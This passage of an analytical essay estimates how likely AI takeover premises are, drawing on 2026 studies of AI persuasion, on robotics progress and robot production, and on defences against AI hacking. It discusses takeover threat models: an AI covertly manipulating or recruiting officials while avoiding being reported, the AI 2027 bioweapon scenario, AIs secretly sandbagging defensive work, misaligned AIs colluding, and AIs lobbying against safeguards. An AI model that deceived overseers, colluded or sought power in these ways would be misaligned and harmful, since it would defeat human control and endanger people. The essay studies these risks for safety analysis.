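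*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, moved people by 13.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

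Much of this advantage came from speed. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A model doesn't need to be especially intelligent to write quickly, so beating human experts in text is weaker evidence of high capability than it seems. The advantage might shrink on a phone call, where an AI has to speak slowly enough for people to follow.

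Neither group estimated a new slope. The 13.9 points lie between the 11.8 that GPT-4o had already reached and the 15.9 that the Levers experiments found for their most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. The issues and control groups differed, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it doesn't suggest that the slope has become much steeper. Neither group tested Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so it is unknown whether the 2026 jump in hacking ability came with a similar jump in persuasion.

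### From opinions to actions

An AI attempting a takeover would need to get people to act, and skill at changing opinions may not carry over well to that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

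The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations in the first experiment, the correlation was only 0.05. That is too few combinations to rule out a moderate correlation, but the second experiment also found a mismatch. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Persuasion may therefore be at least two abilities, and a slope relating capability to opinion change might not apply to actions.

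The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. That would help an AI looking for sympathisers who have not yet acted. The result is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could persuade officials who think the request is wrong.

Donating in the contest with human experts cost people a little more. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

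Outside paid experiments, an AI has to get people talking about a subject before it can persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI assistant covertly argued for or against a universal basic income. Participants had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which it argued its side, and more than half had none. The result is good evidence that covert persuasion is hard to deliver at scale, but weak evidence about the effect of many such conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of four weekly conversations on one topic with each of 770 Italian adults, may help show whether effects build up.

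### Manipulating a few chosen people

Google DeepMind's experiments come closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. In some conversations, they also told it to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India, and one group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

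In the policy conversations, those instructions raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 9 to 30 percent but did not make the AI more successful. The AI generally did better than the cards on policy and investments, but on supplements, without the instructions, it was worse at strengthening beliefs that people already held. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. An AI that manipulates investors well might therefore do badly with a power company's engineers, and tests on the public would not reveal this.

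Weak persuasion can be enough if the AI doesn't need to recruit a particular person. If one official in a hundred would agree to help, an AI that approached 500 of them would almost certainly find at least one. But if one in twenty of those who refused reported the approach, the AI would have only about a one in six chance of finding a helper before the first report.

### Convincing almost anyone

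No experiment has tested whether AI can get most trained people to break important rules. The nearest evidence comes from the contest with debaters, where 48 percent of participants who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect for a conversation of about 15 minutes. Still, about half did not change sides, even though they had nothing to lose by doing so and the debaters had picked the policies they expected to argue for best.

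An AI could move the average by 10 points every time without ever winning over a determined opponent, because the shift can come entirely from people who had no firm opinion. The changes also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This fading matters more if an official has to keep hiding what he has seen than if he only has to be persuaded long enough to hand over a password.

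### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

In 2024, researchers thought they saw a limit to how much more persuasive larger models could become. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) tested single written messages and found that the best models of the day were not significantly more persuasive than a model with seven billion parameters. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, attributed larger models' advantage mainly to writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

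In the Levers experiments, the models then held conversations, which were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages. There may be a ceiling on how persuasive a single message can be, but conversations exceeded it.

The newer results could mean that human resistance sets a limit on persuasion a little further up. People have existing loyalties and limited attention, and according to some theories of communication, there are hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. The contest with debaters offers some support for this reading. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and AI held to human speed made about 12, so tripling the number of claims added only 4 points. If that pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims, which few people could absorb in a quarter of an hour.

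The other reading is that current systems are too weak to show how persuasive more capable ones would be. Testing chess programs only against grandmasters from 1970 on would have produced almost no wins for years, even as the programs improved. Ethical rules also keep researchers from testing blackmail, large bribes or months of false friendship, all of which an AI could use on an official. Human swindlers already talk some people out of their life savings, so people's resistance to persuasion has limits, though swindlers can choose their victims.

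The shape of the measured curve doesn't support one reading over the other. In the Levers experiments, a straight line predicted the results as well as a flexible curve did, with no clear sign of levelling off or speeding up as computing power grew more than 10,000-fold. But every model's effect was small compared with what the persuasion premise requires. A better test would follow people for weeks, ask them to do something they had good reason to refuse, and check whether more capable models persuaded a larger share of them.

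If human resistance kept the probability that persuasion is easy at 0.2 even at high capability, instead of the original 0.8, the probability that persuasion, hacking and robotics are all easy would fall from 0.154 to 0.039. Someone who thought 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely would put this joint probability at 0.097.

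## How closely robotics follows general capability

The robotics premise concerns only how well an AI can control robots. A system could be excellent at this even if only a few thousand robots existed. Some catastrophe arguments also require enough robots to replace human labour. An AI that wiped out humanity would lose the people who run its power stations and chip factories, and Vermeer's list of requirements includes the means to carry on without them.

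AI's ability to control robots and the number of robots available may each lag behind its cognitive skill. Learning to control robots requires training data about physical movement, which is scarce, and producing robots in large numbers requires factories, which take time to build.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts like an adult but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. The usual explanation for this gap, known as Moravec's paradox, is that perception and movement evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over far less time. People find walking across a cluttered room easy because their brains are extremely good at it.

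Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses this to predict that AI will catch up with people first on tasks where it has more data than a person does and where the human brain's methods are less efficient. Scientific reasoning is a good candidate because there is a vast amount of scientific writing to learn from, but tightening a bolt in an awkward corner is a poor one because hardly anyone has recorded what the hand feels while doing it.

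The paradox implies that robotics needs a higher level of general capability than hacking does, but it doesn't make the two premises independent. Erdil also warns against judging what robots will be able to do by how badly they perform now. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming and mathematics, and within a decade AI was good at both.

### METR's comparison across domains

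METR measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares this length across several kinds of work:

| Domain | Task length in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
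| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

The comparison also included RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But METR wanted scores for individual RLBench tasks to check whether the ones that take people longer are also harder for robots. If they aren't, task length is a poor measure of robot skill.

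Driving is the best measured physical skill here, but the data cover only Tesla. They come from drivers' records of how far their cars went before a human had to take over. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead.

METR put computer use about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate, so its delay stays roughly constant, while driving falls further behind every year. A skill that doubles every four months completes six doublings in two years, while one that doubles every 20 months takes ten years. If robotics resembles driving, its delay will be longest for the most demanding tasks, such as repairing a power station.

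### What robots could do by late 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that warehouse robots pick up and move varied objects with over 99 percent reliability in places designed around the robots. Elsewhere, robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and few demonstrations showed them coping with new objects, rooms or tasks. Rivière and Denain regard this lack of transfer as the main obstacle.

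Two of the assessed tasks resemble parts of the robotics premise. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case. The closest any robot had come to assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture was holding planks in place while a person drove the screws, which is far from assembling more robots.

The best test of transfer since then came in September, when the American company Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 rented homes they had never entered. The robots had to put away toys, make beds and fold towels, and an attempt counted as a success only if they finished the whole task without human help. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Robots with the same hardware and task training, but without earlier training on recordings of human behaviour, succeeded 9 percent of the time.

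The homes and objects were new to the robots, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure had already trained its model, Helix 2.5, to do these three jobs elsewhere. A trained worker would also succeed far more often than the robots did. Raising the success rate from 9 to 56 percent multiplied the odds of success by 13, and raising it to 99 percent would multiply them by another 76.

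Other results for unfamiliar conditions look better but come from easier tests. The robot model in *WLA³* (2026) succeeded 82 percent of the time when researchers changed object positions, lighting and background, 16 points more than π0.5, an earlier general-purpose model. Both models had trained on demonstrations of the same six tasks, and changes in lighting and background are relatively mild. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robot models are usually more sensitive to where the camera is and where the robot and objects start.

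### Whether better language models make better robots

The shared-capability argument depends on progress in general AI carrying over to robots, and some of it does. Google DeepMind and the robotics company Physical Intelligence build their robot models on models already trained on text and images. General-purpose language models can also plan a job and keep track of its steps. Rivière and Denain describe a large comparison by the Toyota Research Institute in which a broadly trained robot model did at least as well as models trained for a single task on nearly all tasks.

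Figure's result is partial evidence against a close link between robotics and general capability. Its previous model, Helix 02, was built on an existing model of language and images. Helix 2.5 was instead trained from scratch on recordings of people before Figure taught it the three tasks. It matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, even though it was tested in homes that were not part of its training and Helix 02 was tested at a single site where it had trained. So at least one large advance in robotics did not depend on a better language model.

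If other companies copy Figure, an AI could become much better at reasoning and hacking without becoming better at physical tasks such as making beds. Robotics and general AI would still share computing power, training methods and investors, so the premises would partly depend on each other, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

### The indirect route

A very capable AI might not need to learn physical skills in advance. It could design robots, write their control software, train them in simulation and direct people to build them. This is an example of what Bostrom called indirect reach.

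In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning. He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle, because machines can do skilled physical work under competent control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them.

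This is good evidence that existing machines are capable enough for at least some work. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the people operating those arms had the skill at movement that evolution gave human brains. Much of Binder's argument also depends on his definition of artificial general intelligence. An AI that can do *every* remote job is by definition capable of real-time control, but an AI could prove theorems and break into networks without that ability.

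If the indirect route works, the response curve for robotics stays low at moderate capability levels and rises steeply at high ones. This would tie robotics closely to the other premises at the highest levels, where the link matters most for a long argument. But the AI would still have to test its designs on real machines and wait for people to make the parts.

An AI might not have to persuade anyone to build robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, so companies would want to build as many as they could.

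### How long a large stock would take to build

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two counts of worldwide shipments for the first half of 2026: 19,100, and more than 22,000 from the research firm Counterpoint. It also reports a Chinese industry group's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint later counted more than 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

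Few of the humanoid robots being shipped replace workers. According to Counterpoint figures reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots in total, while billions of people do physical work.

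*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses.

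Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, so a very capable AI might do better. But wartime experience suggests that the expansion would still take years. Even with massive government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War.

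The number of robots an AI needs depends on the argument. Keeping a few data centres and power stations running would take far fewer than replacing the world's manual workers. Humanoids are only one kind of robot, and companies already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year. But most of those arms repeat fixed motions, such as welding in car factories, so an AI that took them over couldn't use most of them for repairs.

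### The industrial explosion

Production could speed up greatly once robots build robots. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes AI first directing human workers, then replacing them with robots, and eventually using molecular machines. With full automation and existing physical technology, they expect the robot economy to double about once a year at first, then faster, because manufacturers usually become more efficient as they gain experience (Wright's law).

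Binder reached a similar figure from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes full automation and no other new technology, and calculates how fast an economy could grow if it concentrated on making more machines. He finds that it could double in about a year, or about two years if people consumed a moderate share of the output. Growth would be slower starting from today's economy, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. He estimates that electricity generation would take four years to double the first time and two years the second.

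If factories made 10 million robots in the first year and doubled their output each year, they would have built more than a billion in total by the end of the seventh year.

A later part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, examines how fast energy production could grow with better technology. Growth is limited by the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. A system with a payback time of P days takes at least 0.69 × P days to double. For today's solar panels in an all-electric economy, P is about 1.6 years. In Binder's analysis of a stripped-down solar power system, which Denain and Ho cited as a rare study of task difficulty, the panels last one year instead of 25. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system's payback time is about ten days, so it could double in seven. Including the energy and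 time needed to build its factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

That design assumes abundant robot labour and solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder accepts that robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, may be harder to scale up than solar panels. A reader quoted in a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected chip production to be the main bottleneck. Binder answers that even a tenfold rise in the cost of chips and robots would barely slow the economy's growth. But a chip factory also takes time to build, regardless of spending.

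Other objections concern whether people would let this happen. Binder replies that regulation in one country would move the factories to another, and that the profits would be too large for everyone to refuse. He adds that if one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. A forum user who shared a Forethought podcast featuring Binder thought his work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but did very little to establish how likely it was.

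Both estimates also start from full automation. They are evidence about how long it would take to build a large stock of robots once robots can do the work, but not about when robots will be able to do it.

### What a delay does to the joint probability

Suppose robots follow the capability they need by L years, because people must first collect training data, test machines and build factories. The robotics premise is then true by year T only if that capability arrives by year T − L:

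P(robotics by T) = P(capability arrives by T − L)

If hacking becomes easy as soon as the same capability arrives, robotics can't be easy unless hacking is. The probability of the robotics premise, given that the hacking premise is true, is

P(capability arrives by T − L) / P(capability arrives by T)

For illustration, let the capability be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next hundred years. The conditional probability of robotics is then (T − L) / T, with T counted in years from now, or zero if the delay is longer than T:

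| Years until the deadline | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The premises about hacking and robotics have the same cause in every row, but what someone can infer from one about the other depends on the period and the delay. Over fifty years, someone who learned that hacking was easy for AI could be almost sure that robotics was too. Over three years, the same person should think robotics was probably still hard, and could be certain of it if robotics lagged by five years.

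A few years' delay between general capability and robotics matters here because the premises have a deadline of 2035, about nine years away. If the capability arrived in 2032 and robots took four more years, the robotics premise would be false. Binder calls a delay of that length "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether artificial general intelligence arrives in 2030 or 2050, which is reasonable if the question is whether robots will eventually replace workers.

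In the two-level example, suppose that, if capability becomes high by the deadline, it is equally likely to do so at any point in the nine years, and that robots follow five years later. In those cases, robots arrive by the deadline only if capability becomes high in the first four years, which has a probability of 4/9. Otherwise, the robotics premise keeps its low-capability probability of 0.1, so its average probability at the high level falls from 0.8 to 0.41. The joint probability of persuasion, hacking and robotics falls from 0.154 to 0.080. The critic's method of multiplying the three marginals would give 0.019, which is still too low by a factor of four.

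The delay may vary with capability level. An AI far above the level it needed might shorten the delay by designing better simulations or simpler robots, which would tie robotics more closely to θ. Companies can also build factories before the capability arrives. If by then they had millions of robots that needed only better software, the delay could be as short as the time it takes to install an update.

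## Defences that grow with the same capability

So far, each constraint premise has had a probability of 0.5 however capable the AI is. That is reasonable for physical limits that more intelligence wouldn't change, but less reasonable for security. If AI becomes good enough at programming to break into government networks, the people who run those networks can use similar AI to find the flaws first.

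### A constraint premise in the two-level example

A fourth premise in the two-level example could be that nothing people have built by 2035 will stop the AI. The persuasion and hacking premises compare the AI with the safeguards of 2026, so this one has to cover every later improvement to them. Suppose its probability is 0.3 if capability is high and 0.7 if capability is low, because security teams would then have little more than today's tools.

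| Capability | Probability of this level | Three capability premises | No effective defence | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | 0.512 | 0.3 | 0.154 |
| Low | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.0007 |
| Weighted average | | 0.154 | 0.58 | 0.047 |

The new premise becomes less likely as capability rises, so its covariance with each capability premise is negative: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.059.

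The joint probability of all four premises is 0.047. A critic who multiplies the four marginal probabilities gets 0.017, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. Linking the three capability premises correctly but treating defence as independent of them gives 0.154 × 0.58 = 0.089, nearly twice the true figure. The 0.58 is the overall probability that no effective defence exists, and most of it comes from cases in which AI is weak. A weak AI would almost certainly fail to satisfy the other three premises. When all three are true, the probability that no effective defence exists is only 0.30.

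Better defences therefore offset part of the effect of the shared capability level. In this example, the probability of having no effective defence at high capability would have to fall to about 0.1 to offset the whole effect, at which point the critic's product would no longer be too low.

### The gap between attacker and defender

Whether an AI can break into a network depends on how good it is compared with whoever protects the network. The hacking premise could therefore refer to the defences of 2035 instead of 2026, with a response curve that rises with the gap

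g = a − d

where a is the attacker's capability level and d is the defender's. The persuasion premise could take the same form if officials had AI advisers of their own. The robotics premise fits less well, because a power station doesn't become harder to repair when somebody else also has a good AI.

Chebyshev's inequality applies to any single number, including the gap g, so if the curves for hacking and persuasion both rise with g, their covariance still can't be negative. But the strength of the link now depends on how uncertain the gap is. Someone who was sure that both sides would have equally good AI would be right to treat the two premises as independent, even with no idea whether that AI would be mediocre or superhuman.

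If a and d each have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the variance of the gap is 2σ²(1 − r). Suppose the thresholds for hacking and persuasion are independent and also have variance σ², and that both premises have even odds. The one-factor normal model then gives these figures:

| Correlation between attacker's and defender's levels | Correlation between the premises | Probability that both are true |
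|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

If each side quickly copies the other's advances, their levels are highly correlated and the premises are almost independent. If one side can keep a breakthrough secret, the gap may be more uncertain than either side's capability, and the link between the premises becomes stronger. A narrow gap would also make each premise less likely, but the table doesn't show this because it keeps the odds even.

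### Buterin's criticism of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030. Once almost everyone is infected, it triggers the weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

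In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. He notes that the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

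He examines three methods of attack in turn. Against disease, he suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. But multiplying the factors assumes that the measures don't overlap. If infected people stay at home, cleaner air in offices prevents fewer infections.

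Buterin expects defence to win against hacking eventually, because developers with good enough AI could find every serious flaw before they released a program. Some flaws would remain where people had trouble specifying what they wanted the software to do, or where security mattered too little to justify the effort. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. He thinks it would be enough at first to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

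Buterin hopes that a high chance of at least partial failure would deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, but he doesn't promise that people would win. The defences he proposes also depend on local authorities that the AI doesn't control, systems that it can't hack all at once, and a public that still wants to defend itself. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

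Buterin's argument challenges anyone who assumes superintelligence from the start. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't produce secure code, he writes, superintelligence must be much weaker than it is in the scenario. This is a good reply if some of those copies work for the defenders.

### Whether the defenders would have an AI they could trust

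In the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns in time how to make a highly capable AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo (2025) argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that an official's AI adviser would therefore be no more trustworthy than the AI it was supposed to guard against. He also expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their rivals, which would leave nobody else to build the defences.

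In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski added that defensive technology would also come from AI. If all the best AIs were allied, they could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or supply a version that didn't work. Even having hundreds of competing companies might not help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, thought people might catch an AI holding back on defences. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for fifty of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could try to train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could visibly work on many defences and neglect only those that would really obstruct it. Some employees would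 suspect the AI, he said, but they couldn't convince enough colleagues. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't make the effort, and Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

They also disagreed about what several misaligned AIs would do. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the proceeds. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people instead and report the others. People could offer such an AI payment through legal institutions they intended to keep, whereas the other AIs, planning to break the law, could offer only promises. Finnveden favoured trying this but doubted people would offer enough.

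In the model, the dispute is about a cause other than capability, namely whether people have an advanced AI they can trust. Suppose that, at high capability, defences fail with probability 0.9 if the best AIs are all misaligned and 0.1 if people can trust at least one of them. If the probability that they are all misaligned is 0.25, the average probability of failure is 0.3, as before. But an argument about AI takeover already assumes that the leading AI is misaligned, and if its rivals had similar training, they probably are too. If the probability that all are misaligned is therefore 0.75, the average rises to 0.7. The fourth premise then no longer depends on the capability level, and the joint probability of all four premises rises from 0.047 to 0.108.

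Buterin doesn't answer this objection in his essay because he deliberately leaves aside whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default. Kokotajlo and Demski have given reasons to expect misalignment to be shared across companies, but how strongly one company's failure predicts another's is still unknown.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A trustworthy AI might also arrive too late. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive, because AI would be improving so fast by then. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months. Davidson disagrees. He argues that building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would each take years, so defenders six months behind would still have time.

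The same delay can mean very different gaps in capability. In the AI Security Institute's faster estimate, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so an AI with a six-month lead can complete tasks 2.4 times as long. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would mean tasks about 7,000 times as long. By contrast, if two countries each doubled their stock of robots every year, the one that started six months earlier would have only about 40 percent more robots.

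Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for physical attacks than for hacking, since an AI has already taken over a test network within hours. The argument also applies in part to pathogens. An AI could make a pathogen much faster than people could install air filters in every building, but as long as the AI needed human workers to run its power stations, it would have a reason to wait until robots could replace them. Defenders could use the years before then to prepare.

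Defenders might use these defences and still lose. Kokotajlo pointed out that even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hackers, the country would still have to face an army of robots from both the United States and China. But he agreed that good countermeasures could prevent the sudden, clean victory in the scenario, and that they would have a better chance if AI progressed more slowly.

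### Proofs and patches

Hacking is the best available test of Buterin's optimism, because attackers and security teams already use similar models. The most encouraging result for defence came in October 2026, when Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write formal proofs about software. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program behaves in a certain way. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

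Claude proved security properties for 123 widely used open-source code libraries in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that none of 239 small test programs will crash or misuse memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model of a particular type of computer, and they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

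A proof improves on a patch because it holds however capable the attacker is. After one flaw is patched, a better attacker may still find another, but if a proof shows that no input can crash a program, and its assumptions are true, no attacker can find an input that does. The attacker would have to look for a false assumption or go around the program, perhaps by persuading someone to hand over a password. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof is only as good as its description of the program and of what the program should do. They think writing this description is now the hard part, which is close to Buterin's exception for software whose purpose people struggle to specify.

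Most defence is still patching, which is slow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. In its first month, they found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The bottleneck in software security moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

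The backlog has grown since then. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, but the 629 patches include some that few users may have installed. Claude had found almost 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed about 6,400 of them. Even Microsoft had trouble keeping up, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026).

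Organisations then have to install the patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this takes a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used. But 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). At the AI Security Institute's faster rate, the length of hacking task that AI can complete would grow by about half in 87 days. The 87-day figure comes from data collected in February 2026, before Mythos Preview, and organisations may have become faster at patching since.

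Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, gives a worse figure for 1,293 firms, with between 86 and 97 percent of their open serious flaws more than 90 days old. Counting only open flaws exaggerates the delay because it misses nearly all the flaws that firms fix within a day or two, but an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

AI should speed up some of this work. It can write patches, but *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports tests on six complex flaws in which ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 often fixed only part of the problem or changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better. But a power company may have to test a patch and shut down equipment before installing it, and a more intelligent AI doesn't remove the need to keep supplying electricity.

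Where one organisation controls both the code and the updates, defenders can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox with Mythos Preview's help. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them. By September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) had found that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

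Anthropic expects a dangerous period while people find software flaws faster than they fix them, followed by much safer software. If that is right, the probability of having no effective defence against hacking first rises with AI capability and later falls. If an AI is first able to attempt a takeover in 2035, that probability has about nine years to fall. An AI able to attempt one in 2028 would face much weaker defences than one in 2035.

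### Warning incidents

People may also strengthen their defences after an AI tries something and fails. *The bullseye framework*, by titotal, relies on this response. In the two-level example, suppose there is an even chance that a serious incident occurs before a highly capable AI appears, and that defences against that AI fail with probability 0.1 if the incident occurs and 0.5 if it doesn't. The average is again 0.3. If people responded weakly, and the incident reduced the probability of failure only from 0.5 to 0.4, the average would be 0.45, and the joint probability of all four premises would rise from 0.047 to 0.070.

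Yudkowsky expects a weak response. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, he pointed out that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down gain-of-function research (making viruses more dangerous in order to study them) or invest heavily in fast defences. He also asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began encouraging them.

Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample. Anthropic and its partners began fixing software flaws on a large scale because of what a model could do in tests, before anyone had used it in a major attack. But success at this is weak evidence about efforts to ban a kind of research or slow down AI development, because those take something away from powerful people, whereas fixing software is in its owners' interest and rarely meets political opposition.

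An incident would link the premises even if the capability level, θ, were known. If an AI attacked a power grid in 2030, governments would learn that hacking had become easy and have five years to prepare. At a given θ, the truth of the hacking premise would then make it less likely that no effective defence exists, so the two premises would not be conditionally independent.

An AI is most likely to give such a warning if it is capable enough to attempt something serious but not to succeed or to realise that it will fail. A more capable AI might wait. If AIs pass through the middle levels of capability quickly, people may see few warnings before an AI arrives that gives none. The probability of having no effective defence could then fall at first as capability increases but rise again at the highest levels, which matter most for arguments with many premises.

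### When capability weakens the constraints

A very capable AI might also remove constraints directly. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build up its robots and weapons in a way that would be safe even if all of the leading company's AIs were misaligned. But he doesn't expect this to happen, because it would slow the country in its race with China, officials would already believe that the AIs were aligned, and AIs with superhuman political skill would lobby against it. Finnveden added that at some level of capability, people probably couldn't judge which AIs were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge.

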